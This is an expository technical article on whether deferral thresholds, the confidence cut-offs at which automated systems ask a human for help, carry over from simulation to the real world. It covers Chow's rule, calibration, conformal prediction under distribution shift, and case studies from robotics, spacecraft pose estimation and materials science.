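# Do deferral thresholds tuned in simulation survive transfer to the real world?

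## What is a deferral threshold, and what would it mean for it to survive?

A deferral threshold is the confidence or uncertainty score at which an automated system stops acting on its own and defers, either to a person or to a safe fallback such as pulling over. The system computes a score for each case and compares it with the threshold. This works for any system that can both act and ask, such as an image classifier that passes some scans to a radiologist, a robot arm that checks which cup its owner meant, or a driverless car that asks a remote operator about a dead traffic light.

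Engineers often choose the threshold in a simulator or on synthetic data because real failures are hard to collect. Simulated data differ from the data the system meets in the world, a difference called the sim-to-real gap, so a threshold that worked in simulation may not work in the real world. It may also work only in part, because a threshold serves several purposes at once and can keep serving some while failing at others.

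### Chow's rule

The theory is older than modern machine learning. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recogniser that may decline to answer. Suppose a wrong action costs c_e, asking costs c_a, and a right action costs nothing. If the system is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_e, while asking costs c_a whatever happens. So the system should act when

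(1 − p) × c_e ≤ c_a, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c_a/c_e.

If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a question, the system should act when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If the penalty for a question is 5, the threshold drops to 50%. Once the two penalties are equal, the system should never ask.

A team that can't set a penalty for asking a question may instead fix an acceptable error rate and let the system act as often as that allows, or fix how often the system must act and minimise errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that all these goals lead to the same kind of rule, a cut-off on expected loss. In Chow's formulation the cut-off equals the penalty for asking, so it stays the same when cases get harder, but a cut-off chosen to meet an error target or a limit on operator time depends on the mix of cases and has to change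 when the mix changes.

Chow's rule also doesn't need exact probabilities, because an error in confidence does harm only when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system with a threshold of 0.8 makes the same decision whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

The formula assumes that the person who answers is right, or that c_a already includes the average loss from their mistakes. Research on "learning to defer" drops this assumption. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the system defers when its own expected loss exceeds the helper's by at least the cost of asking. In the example above, a helper who is wrong 5% of the time raises the expected loss from asking to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the confidence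 threshold falls from 90% to 85%. If the helper is equally reliable on every case, a cut-off on the system's own confidence can still give the best trade-off. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) showed this for chains of models, and also showed that such a cut-off can fail with a specialist helper, which may do even worse than the system on the cases that are hard for the system.

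### From score to probability

Chow's rule runs on probabilities, and most systems supply only a score. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that modern networks often fall well short of this, usually because they are overconfident. The usual summary of the shortfall is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin B_m, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

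ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied the measure to vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. They mostly used the model's confidence before its first movement, and counted a case as correct if the rollout (one complete run at the task) succeeded.

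ECE is an average, so it can be low even when the threshold is badly wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cases fall in a bin with 97% confidence and 97% accuracy, and the other 100 fall in a bin with 90% confidence and 75% accuracy. The ECE is only 0.015. With Chow's threshold at 90%, the system acts on all 100 cases in the second bin, even though their 75% accuracy means it should defer on them as a group.

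The standard way to correct the scores is to fit a curve from raw score to probability on held-out labelled cases. Platt scaling, for instance, fits a two-parameter S-shaped curve. Guo and colleagues state that such corrections require the held-out and test cases to come from the same distribution. That condition isn't met when the curve is fitted in a simulator and used on a real robot.

### The conformal recipe

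Split conformal prediction sets a threshold without needing the score to be a probability at all. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, lay out the procedure:

1. Choose a score for how badly a candidate answer fits a case, such as one minus the model's probability for that answer.
2. Compute it for the correct answer in each of n labelled cases that the model did not train on.
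3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n scores as the threshold.
4. For a new case, keep every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 400 cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 361st smallest score. The set of surviving answers contains the true one at least 90% of the time on average, and this share is called coverage. (Papers on selective classification also use "coverage" for a different quantity, the share of cases a system acts on.) If the n labelled cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so it lands at or below the chosen rank with probability at least 1 − α. The score function must stay fixed while one sets the threshold; *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024)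 makes that the defining feature of the "split" version. A miss rate of 1% needs at least 99 labelled cases, because with fewer the formula gives a rank above n and the only valid threshold keeps every answer.

This becomes a deferral rule if the system acts when only one answer remains and asks for help otherwise, as the robot planner KnowNo does in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). The guarantee holds on average, so coverage can be too high for some kinds of case and too low for others. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes wrongly treat it as a guarantee about each individual case. The average also includes cases in which a person helped. If the guarantee is 90% success and the robot asks for help on half its tasks, all the failures could fall in the other half, so up to 20% of its unassisted actions could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

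### Why people calibrate in simulation

All these methods need labelled outcomes, especially failures. *CalVLA* (2026) notes that failed attempts on a physical robot are expensive and that some damage hardware or create hazards. It suggests a compromise that includes simulated failures checked against real observations.

*SEVI* (2026), a method for safe robot learning, sets its thresholds separately for each task from 50 successful and 50 failed rollouts. A policy that fails once in twenty attempts would need about 1,000 rollouts to produce 50 failures. Measuring calibration takes at least as many. With 100 rollouts in a bin with 90% success, the estimated success rate has a standard error of three percentage points, so a ten-bin ECE with that precision in each bin takes 1,000 rollouts for one model on one set of tasks. Zollo and Zemel tested four models on four sets of tasks, all in simulation.

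Some teams run the entire procedure in simulation. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) used 1,250 simulated decisions to calibrate a rule for when a robot should decline to move. The paper left open whether its simulated force limits would carry over to real robots.

### Four things that may or may not transfer

The most basic property that could survive is the ordering of cases by risk, so that a lower score still means a riskier case. Franc and colleagues call a score "proper" if it ranks cases by their true expected loss, and show that any such score supports the optimal rule once the cut-off is adjusted. There is some reason to expect the ordering to survive. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a simulator study of robot pick-and-place failures, cites earlier work suggesting that the conditions that cause failure tend to carry over to reality even when the numerical limits differ. The study did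 not test this on hardware, so it is a plausible expectation more than a finding.

Calibration measures the map from score to probability, which robotics papers don't always distinguish from ordering. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports "calibration" mainly as a rank correlation between a task's average uncertainty and its success rate. A score can do perfectly on that measure even if its values are far from the true probabilities, so a good result doesn't show where to put a Chow cut-off. Small errors in placing the cut-off may be tolerable. In *SEVI*, moving both thresholds by 20% in either direction changed final success by less than 9% on every task. But that test kept the data fixed, and the data changes when a robot moves from simulation to the real world.

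The help rate, the share of decisions on which the system asks for help, matters because people have to answer. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the driverless-taxi company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty to answer requests from 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sometimes asked for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how requests spiked and a backlog formed, and how delayed responses added to congestion. The protocol for these requests had coped with smaller outages. It dated from early deployment on real streets, so this wasn't a sim-to-real failure, but it shows that a trigger that seems sensible can become unworkable when many hard cases arrive together. Outsiders can't check how close other fleets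 are to that point. Senator Markey's office asked seven US operators in February 2026 how often remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it.

The last thing that could survive transfer is the promised error rate, the figure a safety case would quote. For it to survive, "error" has to mean the same thing in simulation and in the real world. Singh and colleagues count a movement as unsafe if it exceeds a force limit. In their simulator, 45% of candidate movements were unsafe under a single 50-newton limit for every task, compared with 8.6% under limits based on expert demonstrations of each task. The simulated experts used up to 250 newtons to pick up butter. A real gripper picking up real butter is unlikely to produce the same figure, and a different figure would change the limit and therefore the error rate.

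### A worked example

Suppose again that an error has a penalty of 10 and asking has a penalty of 1, so the system should act only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. In simulation, the system is right in 90% of cases with a score of 0.8, so the engineers set the cut-off at 0.8. In the real world, it is right in only 75% of cases with that score. Acting on such a case now has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, compared with 1 for asking, but the system still acts because the score meets the cut-off.

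How bad this is and whether anyone can fix it depend on the other scores. Here are two hypothetical versions of the real world, with 100 cases at each score.

| Score | Right in simulation | Right in reality, order intact | Right in reality, order scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 95% | 80% |

In simulation, the system asks on 100 cases, acts on 300 and makes 17 errors, for a total cost of 270. With the order intact but the cut-off still at 0.8, it makes 40 errors and the total cost rises to 500. The help rate is 25% both times, so a team that watched only the number of questions would not notice the change. The additional errors are silent failures, which are mistakes the system makes without asking or signalling doubt.

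Moving the cut-off to 0.9 fixes the rule by reducing the cost to 350, the lowest any cut-off can reach here. The system now asks on 200 cases and makes 15 errors on the other 200. But this doesn't fully restore the performance seen in simulation. The help rate has doubled to 50%, and 7.5% of actions are wrong, compared with 5.7% in simulation. To get below 5.7%, the system would have to act only at 0.95 and ask on three in four cases.

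With the order scrambled, the system is still 80% accurate overall, but its score no longer separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Acting has an expected loss of 2 per case at every score, so the best policy is to ask every time, for a total loss of 400. Recalibrating on real data wouldn't help. It would correctly assign 80% to every case and bring the ECE to zero, but the system still couldn't use the score to decide when to act.

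Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibration that rescales the scores without reordering them leaves the set of accepted cases unchanged at any given help rate. In their tests on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled photographs, such rescaling improved ECE but left the quality of the accept-or-decline decision largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks, which do reorder the cases, improved the quality of that decision.

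A scrambled order also occurs in practice. Singh and colleagues studied robots that generate several candidate movements by adding random noise to one, then execute whichever a checker rates best. Two easily computed confidence signals, the model's own probability and the spread among the candidates, had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of noise and almost none with safety violations. A cut-off on the model's own probability met a 5% limit on unsafe movements in only 15% of random splits of the data, compared with 86% for a separately trained predictor of violations. These results all come from simulation, where checking the order requires no real-world trials.

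## When does theory say a threshold carries over?

Only one step of the rank argument behind the conformal guarantee can fail when the calibration cases come from a simulator. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows that a new score is at or below the k-th smallest of n calibration scores exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. This holds for any list of numbers. Only the next step, that the new score is equally likely to have any rank, requires exchangeability. With nine simulated scores and α = 0.1, the threshold is the largest of the nine, and a tenth simulated score would exceed it one time in ten. A score from a real robot might exceed it every time, or never. The harm depends on how far the real scores are from the simulated ones.

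### How much coverage a shift can cost

The usual measure here is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Write d for the distance between the simulated and the real scores. "The new score is at or below t" is an event, so for any fixed threshold t

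P_real(score ≤ t) ≥ P_sim(score ≤ t) − d.

The calibrated threshold varies with the calibration sample, but a new real case doesn't depend on that sample, so one can average both sides over all possible samples. The average of P_sim(score ≤ t) is at least 1 − α by the rank argument. Therefore

real coverage ≥ 1 − α − d.

With α = 0.1 and d = 0.25, the floor is 65%. In the worst case, the earlier robot that asks for help on half its tasks would get 70% of its unassisted actions wrong, up from 20%.

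This is a worst case. The actual loss of coverage is the gap between the cumulative curves of the simulated and real scores at the threshold. If the scores differ only well below the threshold, coverage doesn't change, and if real cases are easier than simulated ones, it goes up.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound that also covers dependent data points. For independent data, it allows a loss of up to 2d − d², or 44 percentage points at d = 0.25, so the direct argument above gives a tighter bound when all the calibration cases come from one simulator. They also showed the problem in real data from the Australian electricity market, where the coverage of intervals with a 90% target fell far below 90% for a long stretch.

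More encouragingly, their analysis only needs d to compare scores. Rendered images and camera images may differ so much that the distance between them is close to 1. But reducing each case to a single score can never increase the distance, and may shrink it a lot if the differences lie in features that don't affect the score, such as the texture of the floor. This is probably the best theoretical reason to hope that a threshold from simulation will work. But a conformal score measures how badly the *correct* answer fits, so estimating d requires real cases with known answers, and a shortage of those was the reason for using a simulator.

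### Why a safety margin runs out

If a team knows that d is at most ε, it can calibrate for coverage of 1 − α + ε in simulation so that coverage in reality is at least 1 − α. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) worked out what this requires in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*. For a target of 90%, their formulas give the following:

| Largest shift allowed for (ε) | Coverage needed in simulation | Fewest simulated cases |
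|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.099 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.10 or more | Out of reach | No number is enough |

The margin reaches zero at ε = α because a tenth of real-world cases might then have scores beyond anything in the simulated sample. No finite threshold chosen from simulated scores is guaranteed to cover those cases, so the only safe choice is an infinite one, which keeps every candidate answer and makes the robot ask every time. A finite threshold might still work at d = 0.25, but d alone isn't enough to establish that it will.

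Zhao and colleagues apply this to runtime verification, which predicts during a run whether a machine will meet a formal requirement. In a toy example, they simulated an aircraft's altitude with noise of 3 feet for calibration and 3.5 feet for testing. The estimated distance was 0.142 and the target coverage was 80%. When they calibrated the prediction of the whole requirement directly, only the corrected threshold reached the target. A more cautious score reached it without correction because its margin was wide enough to cover the shift.

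Their larger test used a simulated Franka robot arm that had to carry a small box past a human inspector without going too fast. The range of starting positions differed by one centimetre in each direction between the calibration and test runs. The distance between the two sets of starting positions was therefore just under 0.10, but the estimated distance between the scores was only 0.051, which fits the point that scores can leave out irrelevant differences.

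To get that estimate, they took 800 runs from each setting, fitted a smooth density curve to each set of scores and measured the area between the curves. Both settings were simulated, so 800 more runs cost little. On hardware this would be circular, because a team with 800 real runs and their outcomes could calibrate on those runs and skip the simulator. Zhao and colleagues say that they estimated the shift to validate their algorithms, and that in practice ε can serve as a tuning parameter. That is reasonable engineering, but it makes the guarantee conditional on somebody's guess. (Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as real outcomes arrive, doesn't need ε but does need those outcomes.)

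Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, face the same difficulty in bounding a different quantity, a policy's failure rate, from simulated rollouts. If the simulator is exact, then no failures in 100 rollouts would, for example, put the failure rate below 3% with 95% confidence. To allow for an inexact simulator, they add a tolerance to the bound. A tolerance of 10 percentage points raises the bound to 13%, and no amount of further simulation can bring it below 10%.

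Their measure of shift is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest amount by which the simulator overstates the chance that a run's cost stays below some level. It is never larger than total variation distance, and shifts that make the task easier don't increase it. In one test with a simulated running robot, they varied the starting position less than the original simulator did, and the bound became more reliable. The conformal floor can also use this distance, since only a rise in real scores reduces coverage.

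The user has to supply the tolerance, which the paper acknowledges may be challenging. For a plain success-or-failure outcome, the harmful shift is the real failure rate minus the simulated one, so a team that can justify a tolerance already has a good idea of the real failure rate. The method is still useful for making an assumption explicit ("we trust this simulator to within five percentage points"), but the tolerance has to come from outside the simulation. The paper tested the corrected bounds by giving a simulator the wrong noise level, so here too the "real world" was a simulation.

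### Reweighting the simulated cases

A team that knows *how* the real inputs differ can do better than a blanket margin. Tibshirani and colleagues treat the case known as covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to its density ratio, which is how common such an input is in reality divided by how common it is in simulation:

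w(x) = p_real(x) / p_sim(x).

The threshold is then the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches a share 1 − α of the total. The total includes the new case's weight, which is placed at a score of infinity because its true score is unknown.

Suppose 80 of 100 simulated scenes are bright and 20 are dim, while in the real building 40% are bright and 60% dim. Bright scenes get a weight of 0.5 and dim scenes 3, so one dim scene counts as much as six bright ones.

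Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted test cases. When they resampled the test set to favour certain inputs, coverage fell to 82.2%, and weighting by the true density ratio raised it to 90.8%.

Weighting makes the result less stable, because a few cases now account for most of the total weight. A common rule of thumb puts the effective sample size at (Σw)²/Σw², which for the bright and dim scenes is 100²/200 = 50, or half the number of calibration cases. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) likewise notes that the actual coverage of weighted conformal prediction varies more than it would with the same number of unshifted cases.

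The guarantee also requires the two domains to overlap, meaning that every kind of real input must have some chance of occurring in the simulator. If the real building has wet floors and the simulator never rendered one, the density ratio for a wet floor has a zero denominator, and reweighting dry floors cannot supply the missing scores. Inputs that the simulator produces only rarely are less dangerous. In the example above, the weights add up to 100, so a new case with a ratio above about 11 holds more than a tenth of the total weight. The threshold for that case becomes infinite and the system asks for help, as it should with such a rare input. But this happens only if the estimated ratio is roughly right. Estimating it takes many real inputs, though not their labels, and is hard for high-dimensional inputs such as camera images.

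Robotics can easily violate the other assumption, that the same input leads to the same correct answer. If the real gripper is more slippery than the simulated one, a grasp is less likely to succeed even when the picture of the mug is identical, and reweighting the pictures doesn't correct for this.

Barber and colleagues offer an alternative that uses weights fixed in advance instead of a density ratio. Their bound on lost coverage is a weighted average of how far each calibration case is from the new one. Suppose a team has 20 real labelled cases and 400 simulated ones at a distance of 0.25. With equal weights the bound is 42 points, and with a weight of 0.05 on each simulated case it is 21. Lowering the weight further tightens the bound but leaves the team relying on the 20 real cases.

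### Known failures in new proportions, and unknown failures

The overlap condition matters most for failures, since a simulator may produce the common ones and omit others. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a warning system for a quadcopter. A person watches flights and stops any that look unsafe, and the system stores the aircraft's state at each stop. In later flights, it raises an alert when the aircraft's state is close enough to a stored unsafe state, relative to the recorded safe ones. An alert can hand control to a person, so the cut-off on closeness is a deferral threshold. Conformal calibration limits the miss rate, which is the share of failures that occur without an alert.

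If the distribution of failure states changes after deployment, the limit on the miss rate rises by up to roughly 2d − d², where d is the distance between the old and new distributions. Feldman and colleagues also proved that when the same kinds of failure occur in different proportions, d is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in those proportions.

They then ran an experiment in a simulated room with pillars, where flights tended to hit the upper pillars if they started in the upper half and the lower pillars otherwise. They calibrated on 25 failures with a nominal miss rate of 5%, then varied the share of test flights that started in the upper half from 0 to 100%. When a quarter or half of the calibration flights started in the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% in every test condition. When none did, the miss rate climbed steeply as upper starts became more common in testing,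 staying fairly close to the theoretical bound.

The bound was therefore informative about the missing failure mode but nearly useless for the changed proportions. Going from a quarter upper starts to all upper starts gives d = 0.75, and the bound then guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 95%.

The difference arises because the average miss rate is the sum, over kinds of failure, of each kind's share of failures times its miss rate. If the average is at most 5% and one kind makes up a quarter of the calibration failures, that kind's miss rate is at most 20%, however common the kind becomes. A kind with no calibration examples has no such limit. If the system always misses it and it makes up 40% of real failures, the overall miss rate is at least 40%.

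This suggests that including every important kind of failure in a simulator matters more than getting their frequencies right. The experiment is weak evidence by itself because it included only two kinds of failure and took place entirely in simulation. The arithmetic is general, but it assumes that a given kind of failure produces the same scores in simulation and in the real world, which may not be true of collisions.

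### Asking changes what happens next

A shift can come from the deferral threshold as well as from the world, because each answer from a helper changes the states the system encounters afterwards.

In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) built a software agent that runs on a small language model and passes a decision to a larger one when the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The problem would be the same if a person took the larger model's place. They ran the small model alone for 100 episodes, chose the threshold that would have led to about five requests for help per episode, and then ran the agent with the larger model available.

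In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the combined agent made between 2.9 and 3.7 requests per episode, which is 26% to 43% below the target. In MiniGrid, where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, it made between 3.5 and 5.1. Piatrashyn and colleagues call the discrepancy slight and attribute it to calibrating without the helper. The small model becomes more uncertain as a failing episode goes on. If the helper intervenes early, many of the later, uncertain steps never happen.

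That account is plausible but can't fully explain the shortfall. The paper also tested an agent that asked for help at random, with a probability meant to give five requests per episode. It also fell short in ALFWorld, making 2.7 to 3.7 requests per episode. This agent didn't use the uncertainty scores, so its shortfall must come from having fewer steps per episode than in calibration. Episodes may have been shorter because those with help succeed more often and so end before the 50-step limit, or because the test tasks were different.

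The lower help rate did not obviously reduce success. With one pair of models, success in ALFWorld rose from 68% for the small model alone to 81% with help, compared with 78% for the large model alone. Still, a team that had planned staffing around five requests would have been far off, even though calibration and testing used the same simulated environments. Even a perfect simulator of the robot and its surroundings wouldn't prevent this error unless it also simulated the helper. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest doing a warm-up run with the helper switched on and adjusting the threshold until the help rate reaches the target.

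The same effect can do more harm when a robot uses its alerts to steer. Feldman and colleagues forbade their simulated quadcopter from entering any state that would set off an alert. Collisions fell from 52% to 32% of flights, but the remaining ones moved to the corners of the obstacles, outside the flagged region, where by construction there was no alert. A second design, which flew normally until an alert and then steered towards a recorded safe flight, had a collision rate of 14%. It visits the same states as the calibration flights until the first alert, so the calibration still applies up to that point. This suggests that, for deferral in general, calibrating on unassisted runs supports the first question in a run much more than later ones.

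*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes a related setting, feedback covariate shift, in which new inputs depend on the calibration data. Weighted conformal prediction can be extended to this setting, but computing the weights requires knowing how the data influence later inputs, which a team deploying a robot among people would rarely know.

### When confidence is the wrong thing to threshold

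A threshold can be wrong even when its scores don't shift, if the helper is the kind of specialist that Jitkrittum and colleagues studied. With the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a question, the system should ask when the helper's chance of being right is more than ten percentage points above its own. Here are two hypothetical cases for a household robot with a remote operator.

| Case | Robot right | Operator right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking |
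|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim kitchen, blurred video | 70% | 65% | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Unfamiliar cup, clear video | 88% | 99.5% | 1.2 | 1.05 |

The robot should act in the dim kitchen and ask about the cup. No cut-off on its confidence can make it do both, because any cut-off high enough to trigger a question about the cup also triggers one in the kitchen. The best rule has a loss of 4.05 over the two cases, compared with 4.2 for the best confidence cut-off, which never asks.

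If the simulated operator is always right, Chow's rule gives a threshold of 90%, and the robot asks in both cases. With the real operator, this costs 5.55, more than never asking. The robot's scores could be identical in simulation and reality, and perfectly calibrated in both, so checking them would not reveal the problem. To find it, you need a record of how often the operator is right on different kinds of case.

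## What happens when confidence calibrated on synthetic data meets real data?

Theory does not determine how far real scores lie from simulated ones. Measuring the gap requires setting a threshold on synthetic data, freezing it and applying it to real cases with known answers. Researchers ran several such tests in 2026. Spacecraft navigation is a natural first example because hardly any labelled photographs exist of a given spacecraft in orbit, so engineers have to calibrate on rendered images.

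### Regions that leave out the true pose

A spacecraft that approaches another one to repair or remove it has to estimate the target's pose, meaning its position and orientation, from camera images. SPEED+, a public dataset for this task, contains about 60,000 rendered images of a satellite called Tango and 9,531 photographs of a physical mock-up. The 6,740 "lightbox" photographs use diffuse light, similar to sunlight reflected from the Earth. The 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs use a harsh beam that causes glare and hard shadows. Poses are distributed similarly in the rendered and real images, so the images differ mainly in appearance.

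In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained a standard image network on 28,000 rendered images to output the pose directly. The conformal score was the rotation error, so the threshold was an angle and the prediction region was a cone of that angle around the estimated orientation. Dolgov set the threshold for 90% coverage on 1,000 fresh rendered images and checked it on 1,000 more before applying it to all the photographs.

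Dolgov compared four versions of the network, each trained with three random seeds. In the frozen versions, only a small output stage learned from rendered images, and the rest of the network kept its weights from training on ordinary photographs. In the adapted versions, Dolgov also retrained the last stage of the main network. One version of each kind was trained on images with randomly altered brightness, blur and glare.

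| Network | Altered training images | Cone half-angle | Coverage, rendered | Coverage, lightbox | Coverage, sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 124–132° | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Frozen | Yes | 136–138° | 89–91% | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| Adapted | No | 26–31° | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Adapted | Yes | 28–33° | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |

The threshold worked as intended on rendered images in every version. On real images, the adapted networks' regions covered the true orientation in only 21–38% of lightbox cases and 9–15% of sunlamp cases. For the adapted network without altered images, restoring 90% coverage on sunlamp would require a cone five to six times as wide, which would contain about 78% of all possible orientations.

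The frozen networks kept more of their coverage only because their cones were so wide. A cone of 124–138° contains 42–56% of all orientations, so it would include the true one about half the time even if the network guessed at random. Ranking the four versions by real-world coverage would therefore favor the one that is least informative about the satellite's orientation.

Dolgov concludes that the model does not know it is failing, but the experiment supports a slightly narrower claim: the promised error rate did not hold on real images. Every image gets a cone of the same width, so the output could not have flagged a doubtful image even on rendered data. Testing whether warnings on individual images survive transfer would require a region whose size varies from image to image.

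Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, used such a region on the same dataset. Their network locates 11 known points on the satellite and gives each location a probability. The conformal score for an image takes each point's error in pixels, multiplies it by the network's probability for that location, and keeps the largest of the 11 products:

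score = max over points k of (p_k × error_k).

The score is highest when the network is wrong with high confidence. A threshold τ on the score puts a disk of radius τ/p_k around each located point, so less certain points get larger disks. The prediction set contains every pose that places all 11 points inside their disks.

Sometimes the disks are inconsistent with each other and no pose fits them all. The set is then empty, which marks the estimate as unreliable, and a simple deferral rule could ask for help whenever that happens. If the set is not empty but leaves out the true pose, the failure is silent. Chenni and colleagues set τ on rendered images and counted both outcomes on all the real photographs. (For the 95% target they report only the coverage, which caps the other two figures.)

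| Target coverage | Light | Actual coverage | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Lightbox | 96.6% | At most 3.4% | At most 3.4% |
| 95% | Sunlamp | 96.8% | At most 3.2% | At most 3.2% |
| 90% | Lightbox | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% | Sunlamp | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 80% | Lightbox | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| 80% | Sunlamp | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 70% | Lightbox | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
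| 70% | Sunlamp | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

Lowering the target from 90% to 80% on lightbox more than doubled the share of empty sets, but silent failures also rose fivefold. Normally a system that asks more often makes fewer silent errors. A smaller τ shrinks every disk, which makes some sets inconsistent and leaves others consistent but without the true pose. Among lightbox images with a non-empty set, the share whose set excluded the true pose rose from 9% at the 90% target to 57% at 80% and 81% at 70%.

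Using the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 1 for a question, and counting every silent failure as an error, the 90% threshold gives a total penalty of about 92 per 100 lightbox images and 197 per 100 sunlamp images. Asking about every image would give a penalty of 100 per 100 images.

Chenni and colleagues point out that nothing in the output reveals the lost guarantee, which is true for a single image, but the share of empty sets in a batch can indicate it. An empty set can't include the true pose, so under exchangeability at most a share α of sets can be empty on average. The share of empty sets was above α in all six conditions with a target of 90% or lower. On sunlamp with α = 0.1, it was 15.9%. A team could have noticed this without labelled photographs, but not which of the non-empty sets were wrong. On lightbox the excess at α = 0.1 was only 1.6 percentage points, which would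 take more than a thousand images to distinguish from chance.

### Does a stricter threshold transfer better?

The 95% threshold worked on both sets of photographs, but the 90% threshold failed on both. On sunlamp, coverage fell from 96.8% at the 95% target to 66.0% at the 90% target and 10.6% at the 80% target. Coverage fell this steeply because about 86% of the real scores lie between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the rendered ones.

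These results show how loose the worst-case bound can be. At the 70% target, about 70% of rendered scores but only 1.5% of sunlamp scores fall below the threshold, so the total variation distance between the two score distributions is at least roughly 0.68. At that distance, the bound guarantees no more than about 27% coverage at the 95% target, but actual coverage was 96.8%.

The 95% threshold probably worked here because the network also failed badly on roughly 5% of the rendered images, so the threshold came from failures about as severe as those in the real photographs. A simulator without such failures would have given a much smaller threshold, so this result doesn't show that choosing a very strict threshold is enough. This explanation fits the quadcopter result, where it mattered most that the calibration data included each kind of failure.

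In materials science, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction*. Powder X-ray diffraction identifies a crystalline material from the angles at which it scatters X-rays. They built a system that takes a measured diffraction pattern, finds a matching crystal structure, adjusts its dimensions to fit the measurement and predicts its formation energy (the energy change when the crystal forms from its elements). The system reports an interval around the predicted energy and uses split conformal prediction to set the interval's half-width.

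Wang and colleagues calibrated the interval on 118 clean structures from a database of computed materials, then recalibrated it on 49 structures derived from real measurements. The half-widths are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom (meV/atom).

| Target coverage | Half-width from computed structures | Half-width from real measurements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60.7 | 68.0 | 1.1 |
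| 90% | 89.8 | 154.6 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 109.4 | 235.8 | 2.2 |

Here the loosest threshold was nearly right and the strictest was the furthest off, because the real errors had a longer tail than the synthetic ones. The 95% figure is imprecise, since it equals the second-largest of only 49 errors, but the 90% figure follows the same pattern. The two studies give no reason to expect strict thresholds to transfer better in general. How well a threshold transfers depends on where the real scores cluster, which can't be predicted from the synthetic scores.

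### Recalibrating on 49 real structures

When Wang and colleagues applied the 90% interval from computed structures to 97 structures from real measurements, it contained the reference energy for 53 of them (54.6%; 95% confidence interval 44.7–64.2%). After recalibration on 49 real structures, coverage was 91.8% (80.4–97.7%). They tested each of the 49 against a threshold computed from the other 48.

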